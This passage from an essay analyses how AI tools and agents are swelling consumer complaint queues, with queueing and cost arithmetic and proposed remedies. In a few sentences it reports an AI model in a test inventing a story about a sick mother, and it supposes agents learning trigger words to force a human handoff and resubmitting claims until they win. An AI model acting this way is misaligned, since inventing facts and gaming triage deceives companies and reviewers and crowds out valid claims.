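There is better evidence that AI changes what happens after a case arrives. From a small sample, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated that AI had probably contributed to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. In some types of cases, heavy AI use went with more entrenched positions and affected how many cases reached an ombudsman's final decision. Professional representatives have answered provisional decisions of six to eight pages with AI-written replies of about 200 pages. The service has also asked Britain's financial regulator to clarify how a dispute should reach a human when a consumer's AI agent deals directly with a firm's chatbot, as Ana's does.

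### More cases and longer files elsewhere

Australia's financial complaints authority received over 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23% on a year earlier, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*. Complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman rose by more than 50% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI among the causes, alongside new rights for renters and greater awareness. British tribunals have record backlogs, but *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) treats AI's role as an open question.

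Some bodies object mainly to the length of complaints. South Africa's financial ombudsman receives complaints of more than 100 pages, some of which cite court cases that don't exist (EWN, *AI-generated complaints creating new challenges for financial ombuds in South Africa*). Ireland's data protection regulator has asked people for "something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

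The widest collection of cases, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), covers 84 surges in demand for public services that officials or reputable sources attributed to AI. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some of the letters they received ran to over 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues stress that their data can't show that AI caused any of this. They searched only for surges that someone had already linked to AI, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. In almost all the cases, people used AI to write the text and did the rest themselves, so few of the surges yet reflect agents like Ana's.

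### When a claim is worth trying

A simple economic model shows why agents could make a bigger difference than writing tools. A customer escalates a dispute when her chance of winning, multiplied by the sum at stake, is greater than the cost of escalating. The lowest chance of winning that justifies escalating is therefore the cost divided by the sum.

| Sum at stake | Chance needed if trying costs 10 euros | Chance needed if trying costs 5 cents |
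| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 euros | 20% | 0.1% |
| 400 euros | 2.5% | 0.0125% |

Ten euros is a reasonable value for an hour or so of someone's evening. Five cents is a plausible guess at the price of running an agent. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly estimated that an agent could research, write and submit a council tax appeal with one click for about 12p.

If escalating a dispute costs 5 cents, a customer with a 1 in 500 chance of recovering 50 euros should still try, because the expected recovery is 10 cents. People don't behave like this, because they forget, feel embarrassed, or like the hotel too much to argue. Schmitz and colleagues note that such models describe whole populations better than individuals. But an agent instructed to recover everything its user might be owed doesn't feel embarrassed, so it could follow the model more closely than people do.

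AI may also improve the chance of winning. Shin and Kim found that AI-assisted complaints were more likely to get relief from financial companies, though Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI helps claimants in the German courts.

Escalation also costs the hotel site money. If an employee costs the site 30 euros an hour and spends 20 minutes on a case, each review costs 10 euros. The customer with one chance in 500 of winning spends 5 cents to gain 10 cents on average, and the site spends 10 euros to review her case.

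### How the queue fills

Suppose a company has 100,000 disputes a month and 2,000 staff hours for reviewing them. Each review takes 20 minutes, so its staff can review 6,000 cases a month. If customers escalate 4% of disputes, the 4,000 reviews use two-thirds of that capacity, but if they escalate 30%, the 30,000 reviews require five times what the company has.

Waits become a problem well before staff run out of hours. The table shows the average wait, in working hours, for a single reviewer whose cases arrive and finish at random. The standard formula for this wait is the average case length multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that cases fill.

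| Disputes escalated | Share of capacity used | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 4% | 67% | 40 minutes |
| 5% | 83% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 5.4% | 90% | 3 hours |
| 5.9% | 98% | Almost 20 hours |

Waits would be much shorter if the team shared one queue, but they would still climb in the same way as the team approached full capacity. If the escalation rate stays above 6%, the queue never clears. At 30%, it grows by 24,000 cases a month, and after three months a new customer would be behind a year's worth of cases.

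Longer files can also overload human review, even without extra claims. If AI-written submissions double the reading time to 40 minutes per case, the original 4,000 cases need 133% of capacity.

Some of the extra claims will be valid, which is the best reason not to treat the increase as mere abuse. Suppose 40% of the first 4,000 customers are right, and 5% of the 26,000 who join them. The newcomers then include 1,300 people who are owed money and previously wouldn't have asked. But if staff still review only 6,000 cases a month, in no particular order, they will find about 580 valid claims, compared with 1,600 before. Wider use of the right could therefore mean that it helps fewer of the people it was meant for, unless the company adds staff or finds a way to sort the cases.

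The company could reasonably add enough staff to review all 30,000 cases. That would cost 300,000 euros a month instead of 60,000, or 2.40 euros more for each of the 100,000 disputes. A large hotel site could afford this and would probably recover it through slightly higher prices. The greater worry is that the number of disputes, and the share that customers escalate, may keep rising in response to what the company does.

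### Barriers, automatic payments and trigger words

An organization with a growing queue can make complaining harder, as the CFPB has done since its surge in complaints. People who create an account must now verify both an email address and a mobile phone, and the agency tells them in a notice to dispute errors with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency. It has also proposed a consumer response team 40% smaller than at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026).

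Lenders and credit bureaus welcomed the notice. American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* quotes a lenders' trade group as wanting fewer complaints that don't belong in the system. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* accuses the agency of "deliberately creating barriers" at the credit bureaus' request. Asking people to try the company first is reasonable, but consumers said they had already done so in 88% of the credit reporting complaints that the CFPB forwarded in 2025. Companies' records give different figures, so someone would have to check a sample of complaints to know how many the notice should stop.

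Barriers also tend to stop the wrong people. A ten-page form might take a person half an hour, while an agent could complete it for a fraction of a cent. If the hotel site introduces one, people who write for themselves will give up first, and the agents' claims will keep coming. Schmitz and colleagues expect some barriers to weaken as AI improves, much as picture puzzles meant to detect bots weakened once software could solve them.

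Alternatively, the company can pay small claims without reviewing them. If a review costs 10 euros, the company saves money by paying any claim below that amount, even if the claim is invalid. This works until agents notice that a 9-euro claim costs 5 cents to send and always succeeds. If all 100,000 customers with a dispute sent one, the company would pay 900,000 euros a month to avoid reviews that would have cost a million. The policy would also attract claims from customers with no dispute, and the company would then have to start reviewing claims again or stop paying them.

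Agents could also learn which words get a case to a person. Some people have found such words by accident, like the shopper in Beijing who reached a human only after insulting a bot. An agent's provider could find these words systematically by comparing thousands of chats. If mentioning a lawyer or a medical condition triggers a handoff, every agent will soon mention one, and the company will no longer be able to tell which customers really have one.

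One experiment suggests that writing style alone has a limited effect on how AI systems decide complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told AI models to rewrite US financial complaints in 36 styles without changing any facts, varying the writer's apparent age, education, social status and location. Three AI systems then chose between money, another remedy and no action. Decisions about money differed between two versions of the same complaint 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Changes to relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changes in style.

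This is mostly reassuring, since the systems responded to what the customer said had happened. But it also means an agent gains much more by inventing facts than by improving its wording. In the Vals AI test, for example, Fable 5.1 invented a story about a sick mother. An agent could also exploit the smaller effect of wording if it can resubmit the same claim in new words until it gets a favourable answer. The hotel site could prevent that by linking repeat claims to one booking number.

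### What could stop the spiral

So far, escalation has not got out of control. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain on public services as moderate, and simple responses such as fees seem to have worked. In *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026), the Financial Ombudsman Service's chief operating officer, wrote that AI-written complaints were "not yet a major operational issue for the sector". But both accounts mostly describe people who used AI to write, and both appeared months before Dots and Muse came out.

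Reviewers would have to be almost perfect to deter agents from sending hopeless claims that cost 5 cents each. If they mistakenly pay out 50 euros on one in 100 such claims, each claim is worth 50 cents on average, ten times what it costs to send. The spiral therefore ends only if somebody is charged or penalized for failed claims, if reviews become much cheaper, or if customers have fewer reasons to dispute decisions.

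People who favour easy escalation put most weight on the last of these. They argue that a company will refuse more carefully if it expects its refusals to reach a person. US federal inspectors have suggested the same about automatic outside review of insurance refusals.

Suppose a hotel site wrongly refuses 10,000 refunds of 50 euros each, which saves it 500,000 euros. Every customer who escalates wins, and each review costs the site 10 euros. If 4% of the customers escalate, the site pays 24,000 euros in refunds and reviews and keeps 476,000. If 30% escalate, it pays 180,000 euros and still keeps 320,000. If it must also pay a fee of 100 euros for each case it loses, 30% escalation costs it 480,000 euros, so it gains only 20,000 from refusing wrongly.

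The argument is therefore right that easy escalation puts pressure on the site to make better first decisions, but the pressure is weak without a penalty. It disappears if the queue is a year long, because the site keeps everyone's money while they wait.

### Who would bear the cost of each remedy

Each of the main proposals would place the burden on a different group.

| Remedy | Who bears most of the burden | Effect on the 30,000 escalated cases |
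| --- | --- | --- |
| Refundable deposit of 10 euros | Customers, especially poorer ones | Discourages 50-euro claims with less than a 17% chance |
| Case fee paid by the company | The company, and partly its customers through prices | Reduces them only if the company refuses fewer valid claims |
| Limit per person | Customers with many genuine problems | None if each customer has one case |
| Priority by stakes | Customers with small claims | Same number in a different order |
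| Independent automated stage | Customers with unusual cases | Must settle 87% to bring staff back to 4,000 reviews |

Deposits restore some of the cost that AI removed, but only for people who lose. With a 10-euro deposit, a customer who claims 50 euros risks 10 to gain 50, so she needs about a 17% chance of winning to break even. Even a one-euro deposit raises that threshold from 0.1% to 2%, which would discourage most hopeless claims with little burden on anyone else.

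Some people would still not escalate a dispute because they can't spare the deposit or don't trust the company to return it. Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees deter poorer and more vulnerable people more than others. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI-assisted complaints in areas with fewer graduates, so a high deposit could deter people who had just begun to benefit from AI tools. The company could keep the deposit only when a claim contains invented facts. That would be fairer to honest customers who lose, but it would do little to discourage honest claims with a tiny chance of success.

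The British charge shows that a fee can have a strong effect when a business pays it instead of a customer. In its first year, the share of complaints that claimants withdrew or abandoned fell from 35% to 18%. The charge doesn't obviously cover a customer who complains through her own AI agent, because no claims firm represents her. Regulators could extend it to the agents' providers, which would give OpenAI and Meta a reason to screen out weak claims. But at £250 per case, the providers would probably refuse to help with any small dispute, including Ana's. A charge of a euro or two for each failed claim would make more sense.

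**Company-paid fees** put the cost on the side that made the decision and can improve it. British financial firms already pay £650 for each ombudsman case after their first three, according to Credit Connect. But if a company owes the fee even when it wins, a customer's agent can use the fee as a threat. A firm facing a £650 fee would save money by paying a bad claim for £350, and agents would learn to ask for slightly less than the fee. Charging only for cases the company loses removes that threat, but the company still has to pay for reviewing weak claims.

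**Limits per person** can address Viktor and his 1,000 bookings if the company can check identities, but they don't help with 30,000 customers who each escalate once. They also hurt someone who travels every week for work and has six real disputes a year. A limit on failed claims would be fairer because it wouldn't count the disputes that traveler won.

**Priority by stakes** puts a family that has lost 3,000 euros ahead of someone who wants 50 back, which seems humane, but it can shut out small claims entirely. If a fifth of the 30,000 cases involve large sums, they fill all 6,000 review places. The sum is also a poor measure of how much the money matters to the customer. Requiring the company to pay any claim not reviewed by a deadline would protect small claimants, but it would make small bogus claims profitable again.

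**An independent automated stage** is the only one of the five that could handle the whole volume. Software run by an outside body would examine each file before any employee did. Ideally, the software could only approve claims and a person would make every refusal, as with insurers' software under California's SB 1120, but that would leave staff with too many claims. If 2,900 of the 30,000 claims are valid and the software approves them all, 27,100 remain, which is 4.5 times what staff can review. The software would therefore have to reject most of the weak claims too, and some customers would still insist on a person.

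Its mistakes would matter more than those of the hotel site's bot, because an independent rejection looks authoritative. Priest's results also show that wording would decide a few cases. Rewriting every complaint in one standard style before the decision nearly eliminated one model's bias against less educated writers, but it did not make individual decisions more consistent. An outside body would therefore have to test the software on cases with known answers and send staff any case with conflicting evidence, such as Ana's.
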